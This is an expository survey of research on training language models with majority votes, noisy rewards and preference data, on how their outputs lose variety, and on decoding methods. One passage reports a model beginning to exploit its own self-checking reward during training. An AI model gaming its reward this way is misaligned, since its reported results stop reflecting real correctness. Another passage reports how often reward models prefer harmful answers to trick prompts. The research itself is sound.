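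Wrong votes still seem to be the main cause of collapse in vote training. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics, using either reference answers, all the votes, or only the correct votes. When they used all the votes, accuracy rose and then fell sharply, and the share of correct votes was already declining before the fall. Training stayed stable when they removed the wrong votes.

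A developer needs reference answers to know which votes to remove, but may not need them for every question. In the same paper, the researchers trained a classifier to pick the questions where a reference answer would change the update most. With reference answers for 20% of the questions, training consistently beat TTRL. The choice of questions mattered, because correcting randomly selected wrong votes did not prevent collapse.

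*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which training rewards a popular wrong answer and so increases its share of the next vote. The paper's method adds a check with external tools, which can stop a wrong answer from winning the vote. Both remedies work by adding correctness feedback.

Some models train much longer than others before they collapse. In He and colleagues' experiments, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of the Qwen model with further training stayed stable. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training with reference answers. The team proposes the time to collapse as an efficient way to choose a model and says that it needs no reference answers. But measuring it by their definition does require them, because they define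 collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards match those from an answer key.

A model's judgements of its own answers can also serve as the reward. He and colleagues tried this on an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, a task where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The model's verdicts on its own solutions worked much better as a reward than low entropy did. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own checking and the rewards became less accurate, but they later recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising throughout. This approach suits tasks where checking takes less skill than solving. A model that has learned a false historical claim, by contrast, may well accept it again when asked to check it.

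### Small sets of questions

Collapse seems to require a training set with many different problems. He et al. trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. The model did not collapse on sets of 32 or 128 problems, but it did on sets of 512 or more. When they trained on 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and then levelled off, both on those problems and on a separate set.

They suggest that training on a small set leads the model to memorise isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. The KL divergence from the original model supports this, as it was only 0.057 after training on 32 problems and about twice that after training on 512.

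Another likely reason is that the votes become unanimous. With 32 problems, the model soon gives the same answer to each one every time, right or wrong. All its samples for a problem then earn the same reward, so training has almost no further effect. With thousands of problems, the samples always still disagree on some.

Small training sets improved accuracy even when their labels were wrong. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was incorrect. The model soon settled on wrong answers to all of them, but its accuracy on two other sets of competition problems still rose.

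They saw the same effect when they trained the model on single problems. They chose six on which its most confident answer was usually wrong, and trained on each separately. Each time, the model began to solve two unseen problems it had previously got wrong. These two were favourable cases, since the model had also learned to solve them when trained on them directly. But the result shows that training on a wrong answer to one question can correct the answer to another.

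### Why wrong votes can cancel

In Zuo and colleagues' experiments on AMC, another set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above its initial maj@16. Accuracy could not have passed that level if training had only moved the model's answers to each question towards its original majority answer for that question. Training on some questions must therefore have changed the answers to others.

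Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to all the questions sharing the model's parameters. Each training step applies the sum of the changes computed from every question in a batch. With 64 to 128 questions per batch, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the answers to its own question and mainly affects the summed change.

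In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer and at least one correct sample. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the combined update from votes would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

Errors that point in random directions largely cancel when added together. Suppose each question contributes one unit in a useful direction shared by all the questions, plus an error of four units in a random direction. Over 4 questions, the useful part adds up to 4 units and the errors typically add up to about 8. Over 256 questions, the useful part adds up to 256 and the errors to about 64, because the total of random errors grows with the square root of the number of questions. If the errors all pointed the same way, they would add up to 1,024.

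Suppose a random process flips each correct reward with probability ε. The expected reward for an answer that should get r is then

(1 − 2ε) × r + ε

Training compares each reward with the average for its group, so the constant ε added to the expected reward cancels out. The expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its original size, or 60% when 20% of rewards are flipped.

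### Which errors are shared

Wilson and colleagues compared the directions of updates using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The table compares the expected update from each reward with the expected update from reference labels. The figures all come from the same answers by Qwen3-1.7B-Base, before any training. They are estimates, so they can slightly exceed 1.

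| Reward | Rewards that differ from the labels' | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Labels with random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Labels with flips by a length rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Labels with more flips by the length rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Answer with the highest total self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Answer from a randomly chosen sample | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 |

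The length rule marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct. It made as many mistakes as the random flips did, but its mistakes all favoured short answers. When 20% of the rewards were wrong, these mistakes turned the update about 73 degrees away from the direction the labels gave. The share of wrong rewards therefore matters less than whether the mistakes follow a common rule.

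The learned reward model's mistakes were strongly shared across questions, but they changed the update's direction by only about 11 degrees. So on mathematics problems, at the start of training, preference scores can produce an update in almost the same direction as an answer key would. This doesn't rule out over-optimisation later in training.

Majority voting produced the update closest to the one from the labels. Across five Qwen and Llama models, the estimated cosine between the two updates, averaged over a very large number of questions, was between 0.997 and 1.013. On an actual batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the two updates were about 22 degrees apart at the start, 36 degrees at step 10 and 14 degrees after 20 steps. The researchers have no explanation for the larger angle at step 10.

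The comparisons leave out questions on which the samples were all correct or all wrong, since reference labels have no effect there. Votes can still have an effect by making a wrong answer more frequent. Including these questions adds a good deal of noise. When Wilson and colleagues included them, the expected cosine was still 0.985, but the part of the update at right angles to the label update grew from 0.43 to 0.75 times the label update's size.

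### Where reference labels stay ahead

Similar update directions did not lead to equally good models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same mathematics problems, once with votes and once with reference labels. After 20 steps, they tested both models on MATH-500:

| Measure | Before | Votes | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| maj@64 | 74.7% | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| Gain in single-answer accuracy | – | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |

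Training on votes produced about nine tenths of the improvement in single-answer accuracy, but only about a quarter of the improvement in maj@64. This is roughly what we would expect from sharpening, which makes a model give its most frequent answer more often. That raises single-answer accuracy without changing the majority vote.

But some votes did change from wrong to right. Among the 134 hardest test problems, none of which the model had trained on, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After training on votes, 13 of these (19.7%) had a correct one. When the researchers split the trained model's samples in half and compared the two votes, only 7.3% changed from wrong to right between the halves, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

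It isn't clear why the labels did better. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap, so too few errors cancelling is probably not the reason. The vote labels have to come from the current model. When the researchers labelled the trained model's answers with the original model's votes, the labels were nearly as accurate (33% correct, against 35%), but the part of the update in the right direction fell from 98% to 63% of its full size.

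The researchers ran each kind of training twice, on one model, for only 26 steps and with no KL penalty. The results on other models concern the direction of updates before training, so they can't show whether those models would keep improving or collapse.

### Early lock-in

The sharpening formula assumes that one answer leads from the start. When two answers are close, the first few samples may decide which one wins. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro. Most runs used a single question and stopped once one option reached a probability of 95%. In a separate test, they continued training for 300 steps, and the winning option did not change on any of the 1,792 questions that had reached this point.

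If each answer had its own adjustable score, the chance of the runner-up winning would be roughly

P(Z > gap / (σ√η))

Here Z is a standard normal random variable, the gap is the initial difference between the two answers' scores, η is the size of each training step and σ summarises the noise in the votes. If the gap is half of σ√η, the runner-up wins about 31% of the time. Dividing the step size by four reduces this to about 16%.

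Smaller steps therefore favour the answer that leads at the start, which helps only if that answer is correct. For one model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions.

In a real network, the answers share parameters, so training that makes an unpopular option less likely can also lower the score of a related option. If this affects the leader more than the runner-up, the runner-up may win even when it starts well behind. Hwang and colleagues measured these links before training and used them to predict which option would win. In tests with new settings, the average Brier score of their predictions was 0.06 to 0.08 lower than that of a simple statistical model fitted to the outcomes.

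Developers can use these predictions to find the questions on which the outcome is still undecided, but not to tell which answer is correct. A developer with a limited budget could look up the answers to those questions first.

Training on other questions can also overturn a question's initial majority answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. When Hwang and colleagues trained on 64 questions together, the answer that was most common at the start won on 68% of them, compared with 83% when they trained on each question separately. The experiments used single-letter answers and no KL penalty, so results may differ for long written solutions.

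### Gains from rewards that ignore correctness

Most of the evidence for vote training comes from Qwen models, which sometimes improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Shao and colleagues (2025). So a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the votes supplied information about which answers were right.

One of the rewards in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) penalised length regardless of what the answer said. The table shows single-answer accuracy over six mathematics tests, and separately on one of them, AIME 2026.

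| Model and test | Before | Length penalty | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all tests | 41.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2026 | 9.2% | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, all tests | 42.7% | 52.7% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2026 | 7.1% | 14.4% | 12.7% |

The models had probably been writing too much. Qwen3-8B started at only 67.9% on MATH-500 with its reasoning mode on, although Zuo and colleagues measured 82.3% for the same model with it off. Many of the solutions written in reasoning mode may have reached the length limit before giving an answer, and a length penalty would fix this without teaching the model any mathematics.

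Part of TTRL's success may also come from shortening the model's answers. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, its accuracy was 25.9% on the easiest problems and 36.3% on medium ones, so difficulty can't have been the main cause of its errors. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on those problems was 71.2%.

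In Wilson and colleagues' run with reference labels, the share of answers with a readable final result rose from 67% at the first step to 84% at the eighth. Unreadable answers get a reward of 0 under both votes and labels, so some of the close agreement between vote-based and label-based updates probably reflects answer format rather than mathematics. Votes fell furthest behind labels on maj@64, which excludes unreadable answers.

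Favouring short answers can help a model that writes too much, but it can also harm one that doesn't. The length rule in Wilson and colleagues' test favoured short answers and turned the update away from the direction given by the labels. They used the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, while Zhang and colleagues used the fully trained version in reasoning mode.

Test contamination is another possible explanation. If a model's pretraining data included a test's answers, voting might recover them from memory. Wilson and colleagues compared their training problems with MATH-500 and found one exact match and 22 close ones among its 500 problems, but this comparison doesn't cover Qwen's pretraining data. AIME 2026 is a better test because it appeared after all the models that Zhang and colleagues used were released. Memorised answers can't explain the gains on it, but those gains came from length and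 certainty rewards, not votes.

Results on Llama models suggest that votes contain useful information. In the TTRL experiments, majority voting raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500 by 15 points. Zhang and colleagues tested label-free rewards that did not use votes, and all of them lowered the same model's accuracy from the start. Wilson and colleagues collected results from other papers in which voting gave two Llama models 69% and 92% of the gain from reference labels.

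All of Zhang and colleagues' label-free runs eventually collapsed. They reported results from the version of each model with the highest validation accuracy, which requires reference answers to identify. The published gains therefore show what a developer could achieve by using reference answers to decide when to stop training.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The formula from He and colleagues is mostly compatible with Wilson and colleagues' measurements. The formula describes what happens when training keeps rewarding the majority answer to one question and nothing else interferes, whereas the measurements cover training steps that combine hundreds of questions. He and colleagues also found that training on wrong answers can improve other answers, which fits the idea that questions share parameters. Wilson and colleagues' results also show sharpening, since single answers improved much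 more than votes.

The accounts disagree about how much training on votes can improve a model. He et al. conclude that such rewards amplify existing preferences instead of correcting them. The 13 corrected majority answers suggest that this training can also change which answer a model prefers, even on questions outside the training set. The model may already have been able to produce the correct answers, which would be consistent with both accounts.

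It is harder to explain how the errors that cancel in Wilson and colleagues' runs could cause the collapse seen elsewhere. Their analysis of the errors covered nine steps, during which the model saw each problem only once. The errors added up slightly faster than random ones would, but more slowly than the useful part of the updates. If this continued, the errors would matter less and less, so collapse requires something to change later in training, such as the errors becoming more alike or the useful part running out. The falling accuracy of the votes in *When Self-Belief Misleads* fits either explanation.

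Wilson and colleagues also expect problems when a model trains repeatedly on the same questions, because errors could accumulate. Yet in He and colleagues' experiments, training on small sets stayed stable over hundreds of passes. Unanimous votes may also explain this, since they would stop the training before the errors grew large.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Wilson and colleagues predict that voting will do worst on widely shared misconceptions, which their experiments did not test. A model that has learned to repeat popular beliefs may make the same kind of mistake on many questions, and training on its votes would reward that habit each time.

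## Why trained outputs become average or typical

Training on votes openly rewards a model's most common answers. Preference training can also favour common answers, even though nobody counts how often the model gives them. People often call the results "average", but they may mean any of four things:

- Pooling: a developer fits one reward model to raters who disagree with one another.
- Concentration: the model gives its most typical answer much more often than before, and its other answers less often.
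- Hedging: a single answer takes a position between several others, or lists them without choosing.
- Similarity across models: models from different developers give much the same answer.

Pooling, hedging and concentration on one answer can each occur without the others. A model that always dates a treaty to 1912 has concentrated on one answer but isn't hedging. Pooling can lead to hedging, but only if raters find hedges acceptable.

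### Why the result is not a blur

Suppose a program has to predict a photograph, and its error is the squared difference in brightness at each point. If the person is equally likely to face left or right, the prediction with the lowest average error is the mean of the two possible pictures, a blur that looks like neither.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and then writes one of them. If half of its training texts date a treaty to 1912 and half to 1918, it will give each year a probability of about 50% and write one or the other. It is unlikely to write 1915, the mean, unless some of the texts give that date. So when a trained model writes something that reads like a compromise, either that text was already fairly probable or raters gave high scores to texts like it.

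### One reward for raters who disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when its raters disagree for reasons that the data don't record, such as who they are or which instructions they followed. They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

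Borda count of a = average over all answers b of P(a beats b)

The fit is best when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An answer's predicted wins increase with its score, so an answer that wins more comparisons overall must get a higher score. The proof assumes that the number of comparisons is unlimited and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

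Suppose three equal groups of raters each believe a different answer to a question: A, B or C. Every group ranks a hedge second and has no preference between the other two answers. The hedge then beats A in two thirds of comparisons, because everyone except A's supporters prefers it, and the same holds for B and C. A, B and C each win half of their comparisons with one another. Although no group ranks the hedge first, the fitted reward model scores it about 0.69 points (the natural logarithm of 2) higher than A, B or C.

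If the reference model gives each answer a quarter of the time, the solution formula leads to these probabilities:

| Answer | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 25% | 40% | 57.1% | 99.7% |
| A, B and C, each | 25% | 20% | 14.3% | 0.1% |

If A is correct, accuracy falls from 25% to almost zero, even if A's supporters are the only raters who looked up the answer. If A gains supporters and the remaining raters split evenly between B and C, the hedge keeps the highest score until more than 60% of raters favour A. When A's share is between 50% and 60%, most raters would choose A over the hedge, but the hedge still scores higher because it does better than A against B and C.

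The hedge would count as wrong on an accuracy test, but every claim in it may be true, so factual precision would not necessarily fall. If nobody knows the answer, the hedge may be the best response. The example also depends on raters ranking the hedge second. Raters who prefer confident answers might rank it last, though a hedge can sound confident, as in "There are three main explanations".

Comparisons also don't record how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but a few would benefit enormously. The reward model learns to favour leaving the grant out, although mentioning it does more good on average. Similarly, a rater who knows that an answer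 is false counts for no more than one who has a vague hunch that it is true. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. However, the ranking does match the average if the disagreements are random noise that affects every answer in the same way.

They also tested pooling on Anthropic's hh-rlhf comparisons, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer, a reward model fitted to the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time. A reward model fitted to the harmlessness comparisons did so 3.7% of the time, and one fitted to both did so 25.1% of the time.

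Their remedy estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Judging answers by the low end of the range cut the 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. A developer can use the range to see where raters probably disagree, but not to tell which raters are right.

Pooling many labellers' preferences also affects style. Lambert says trained models' answers are long partly because developers fit the models to the average of those preferences. Some users prefer short answers, but the average favours longer ones.

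Models may also hedge for reasons unrelated to raters. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok labelled 65.3% of a set of Bengali social media posts "Neutral" in sentiment and put 51.8% in the category "Other", with very similar results from all four. The paper attributes this to the instructions rather than to any one model. Many of the posts may have been neutral, so these shares don't show how often the models were avoiding a definite label.

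### A taste for familiar text

Raters who agree with one another can also make a model's answers less varied. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people have a typicality bias, meaning that they prefer familiar text. The paper cites psychological research suggesting that people like what they have often seen and find text more truthful when it is easy to process.

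They measure an answer's typicality by its log probability under a base model, and write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y given x) + noise

Here r_true is how useful the answer really is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the solution formula and leaving out the noise gives

π_new(y given x) ∝ π_ref(y given x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". If α is zero, γ is 1, and equally useful answers keep their original proportions. If α is positive, γ is above 1, and the most probable of them gains at the expense of the rest. A smaller β makes the effect stronger. The table shows three equally useful answers with α at 0.5:

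| Answer | Reference model | β = 1 (γ = 1.5) | β = 0.5 (γ = 2) | β = 0.1 (γ = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most typical | 50% | 58.2% | 65.8% | 95.2% |
| Second | 30% | 27.1% | 23.7% | 4.4% |
| Third | 20% | 14.7% | 10.5% | 0.4% |

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair sharing a prompt and a correctness rating. The more typical answer in a pair tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

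This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence of how strongly they favour it. A typical answer may also be clearer or more relevant, and raters may prefer it partly for those reasons. The estimate also uses log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. If the answers were all 100 tokens long, the α in the formula would be a hundredth of the estimate, and the sharpening would be far weaker than in the table.

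Using language models as judges may not help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that model judges favour text they can easily predict. The paper itself found that later training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which text it favours as a judge. People's writing is usually less predictable than the text a language model rates most probable, so the most predictable text isn't the most human.

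Zhang and colleagues also found that much of the lost variety is still in the model. A trained model asked to name an American state mostly answers California or Texas. When they instead asked for several answers with a probability for each, Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities for the 50 states, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. In creative writing, this kind of prompt made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from a direct request and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy. At least some of the concentration therefore comes from how the model responds to an ordinary request rather than from what it has learned.

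### When the variety disappears

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled comparison of RLHF and supervised fine-tuning in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After RLHF, the summaries of a given post varied much less in wording and meaning than after supervised fine-tuning alone. A third measure of variety, based on how often summaries contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference. Initial tests on general instructions also showed no clear effect, but the team suspected that their measures don't work well on long answers.

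Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, likewise blame the loss of variety on RLHF and DPO but not on supervised fine-tuning. Newer measurements separate the stages less clearly. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from one 7-billion-parameter model before and after each stage. The ten answers to a question fell into an average of 9.28 groups for the base model, 8.63 after supervised fine-tuning and 8.01 after DPO, so the two stages reduced variety by about the same amount.

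The paper nevertheless calls DPO the main cause, because the share of questions on which all ten answers fell into one group rose from 1.5% to 4.0% at that stage, or from three questions to eight. The same share was 28.5% for Qwen3-14B, so the size of the effect varies a lot between models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's finding that 40–79% of TruthfulQA questions get answers with a single meaning after alignment, but such figures depend on how researchers decide that two answers are the same.

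In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. They had an unusually complete set of models to compare because the developers of Olmo 3 publish a version from every stage. The table shows how much variety changed at each stage, as a share of the base model's variety.

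| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

The Think version learned in its first stage from 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, while the Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data strongly influence when variety disappears. However, Instruct's first stage started from the Think model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. In versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, 93% of the variety remained.

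Preference training is therefore only one cause, and in the Think model a minor one. The outputs kept a varied vocabulary while their meanings converged, so a reader who saw only a few answers might not notice the loss of variety. This loss is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the human texts they should resemble, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety.

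### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual objective produces concentrated outputs even when training works perfectly, despite a KL penalty that keeps the trained model close to the reference model. Their argument follows from the solution formula. A small β turns a slight difference in reward into a large difference in probability, while equal rewards leave the ratio between two answers' probabilities unchanged. If the reference model gives one correct answer nine times as often as another with the same reward, the trained model will do the same at any β.

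GX-Chen and colleagues therefore raise the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives. If the reference model gives one answer nine times less often than another, the rarer answer needs β × log 9 more reward to become equally probable. They report more variety with no loss of quality. The method relies on the reward to identify good answers, so it would also make rare wrong answers more common if the reward model missed their errors.

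*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only opposes the resulting pressure towards collapse. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by the answer's probability, so that rare good answers count for more. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the penalty prevents collapse, but proves only that no answer's probability falls to exactly zero. In the example with three groups of raters, the correct answer would meet this standard with a probability of 0.1%.

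These papers seem to disagree partly because they compare the penalty with different alternatives. Without a penalty, the best strategy is to give only the highest-scoring answer, so adding one preserves some variety. But the penalty also makes it harder to train a model to give all good answers equally often, because it preserves the reference model's tendency to give typical ones.

The experiments suggest that models can lose variety even without a KL penalty. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage had no such penalty, yet the Instruct version lost 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K at that stage. A stronger penalty doesn't always preserve variety. When Kirk and colleagues increased it, the summaries became less varied, although the formula predicts that they would move back towards the more varied supervised model. The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which their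 runs may not have reached.

Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* points out that developers measure the penalty on a limited set of text, and that a large model can stay close to the reference model on that set while changing a great deal elsewhere.

### Similar answers from different models

If every developer's model gives the same typical answer, asking several models adds little. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, using 100 real requests, each with many possible good answers. They sampled 50 responses per request from each model, turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and scored how similar pairs of responses were, with 1 as the maximum.

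Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Most responses to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these scores lack a suitable comparison. Responses to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but two responses to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, 20–32% still scored above 0.8. The original same-request pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic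 and format don't fully explain the high scores. Neither team collected human responses to the same requests, so nobody knows how similar people's answers would be.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses and a weaver in 13.6%, while many other comparisons appeared rarely. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They therefore reject the description of two clusters but confirm that one answer dominates on this topic.

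Jiang and colleagues don't show that preference training made the models alike. They suggest shared training data, or training on text from other models, as possible causes.

Similarity between models matters for accuracy because people may treat their agreement as evidence. If three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority answer is right 78% of the time. If they always make the same errors, it is right only 70% of the time. Models that use similar metaphors may not share factual errors, but the similarity is a reason not to assume that their errors are independent.

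### When the typical answer is right

Concentrating outputs on the typical answer raises accuracy when that answer is correct. On GSM8K, the base version of Olmo 3 solved 56% of problems in a single attempt, while the Think version solved 93%. With 16 attempts per problem, all the versions solved 94–97% of the problems at least once. The training mostly made the model give correct answers more reliably, and much of the variety it lost would have been mistakes.

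Trained outputs can become less varied because the model gives fewer wrong answers or because it gives a narrower range of correct ones. Karouzos and colleagues measured these separately and found that the share of each depends on the task. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 38% of the lost variety on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* also found that the effect differed by task, as models more often wrote efficient code but stopped sharing diverse opinions.

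A model's accuracy does not come from narrow outputs, though. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think model from reasoning before it answered, its accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on a set of geometry problems, but its answers were no more varied.

Typicality bias reduces accuracy most on rare facts. Suppose a question has one correct answer and one common misconception, raters give the correct answer half a point more for being correct, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. If the reference model gives the misconception twice as often as the correct answer, training raises the probability of the correct answer from 33% to 70%. If it gives the misconception five times as often, that probability falls from 17% to about 1%. Without typicality bias, training would have raised it from 17% to 97%.

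In general, when β is small, the correct answer wins only if

points for correctness > α × log(probability of misconception / probability of correct answer)

So even if raters prefer the true answer when two answers are equally familiar, their preferences can still train a model to repeat a misconception. This can also happen on questions where most sources are wrong, such as when a recent finding has overturned an older one.

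These errors may also be harder for developers to detect. Developers often estimate a model's uncertainty by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree. If training has made the model give the same answer every time, the samples will agree even when that answer is wrong. *The Alignment Tax* studies the loss of variety for this reason.

Performance also suffers on tasks that allow many attempts. Suppose one model has a 30% chance of solving each of ten problems on every attempt, while another always solves five of them and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the second model is more accurate, at 50% compared with 30%. But if each model gets ten attempts per problem and a program can check the answers, the first will solve about 97% and the second still 50%.

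## Greedy decoding, sampling and search

What a language model writes depends on both its probabilities and the decoding procedure a developer chooses to turn them into text. Two developers can get different accuracy from the same model on the same questions if one takes the most probable token at every step and the other compares dozens of finished answers.

Search-based decoding compares several whole or partial answers by some score before choosing one. The score may come from the model's own probabilities, a reward model or a check on correctness. Developers use the same signals in training, so search raises the same question of whether the highest-scoring answers are correct.

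### One question, seven procedures

Suppose a model answers a question in two tokens. The first token starts either method A, with 60% probability, or method B, with 40%. The second token is the final answer.

| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, then 7 | 0.6 × 0.5 | 30% |
| A, then 8 | 0.6 × 0.3 | 18% |
| A, then 9 | 0.6 × 0.2 | 12% |
| B, then 8 | 0.4 × 0.9 | 36% |
| B, then 7 | 0.4 × 0.1 | 4% |

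Over both methods, the answer 8 has a total probability of 54%, 7 has 34% and 9 has 12%.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It picks A and then 7, so it misses the most probable path, which starts with B. The method is deterministic, so running it again gives the same answer rather than a second candidate to compare.

Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so it gives 8 on 54% of attempts. Most developers adjust the probabilities with a temperature τ, which raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales them to sum to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which raises the chance of starting with A from 60% to 69% and lowers the chance of ending with 8 to 47%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

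At each step, beam search extends the partial answers it has kept and then keeps a fixed number of the most probable results. If it keeps two, it still has both A and B after the first step and then finds B-8, the most probable path at 36%. Beam search that keeps only one partial answer is greedy decoding.

Voting draws many samples and returns the most frequent final answer. An answer's score is the number of samples that give it, regardless of how they reached it. With enough samples, voting returns 8 in this example.

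Power sampling raises the probability of each whole path to a power α, rescales, and samples from the result. With α at 2, the path B-8 has weight 0.36² and A-7 has weight 0.30², and 8 gets 60% of the probability. Squaring token by token gave 8 only 47%, because it favours A before accounting for how the answer might continue.

Best-of-N draws N samples and keeps the one with the highest score. The developer chooses the score, which can be a reward model's output, the result of a test or the language model's own probability for the text.

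Tree search builds a tree of partial answers and explores the promising branches further. It can judge a branch by finishing it many times and averaging the scores of the results. If a checker accepts only the answer 8, branch A scores 0.3 and branch B scores 0.9, so the search concentrates on B. If it accepts only 7, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.1, so the search concentrates on A.

The table shows how often each procedure gives the right answer, first if the right answer is 8 and then if it is 7.

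| Procedure | Source of the score | 8 is correct | 7 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Next-token probability | 0% | 100% |
| Sampling | None | 54% | 34% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | Next-token probability | 47% | 46% |
| Beam search, width 2 | Path probability | 100% | 0% |
| Voting, many samples | Agreement | 100% | 0% |
| Power sampling, α = 2 | Path probability | 60% | 34% |
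| Best-of-N or tree search with a reliable checker, many samples | Correctness | 100% | 100% |

The model's probabilities are the same in both columns. Beam search and voting consider more possibilities than greedy decoding, but when 7 is correct they are always wrong and greedy decoding is always right. Only the method in the last row, which uses correctness feedback, does well in both cases.

### The most probable text can be empty

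Machine translation researchers learned early that a more thorough search can give worse results. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced a search that always finds a translation model's most probable output. Adding words to a translation cannot raise its probability, so the search could safely abandon any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

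"On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors: Cat Got Your Tongue?" (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) found that beam search missed the most probable output for more than half of the sentences. But that output was often an empty translation, so beam search produced better translations by missing it.

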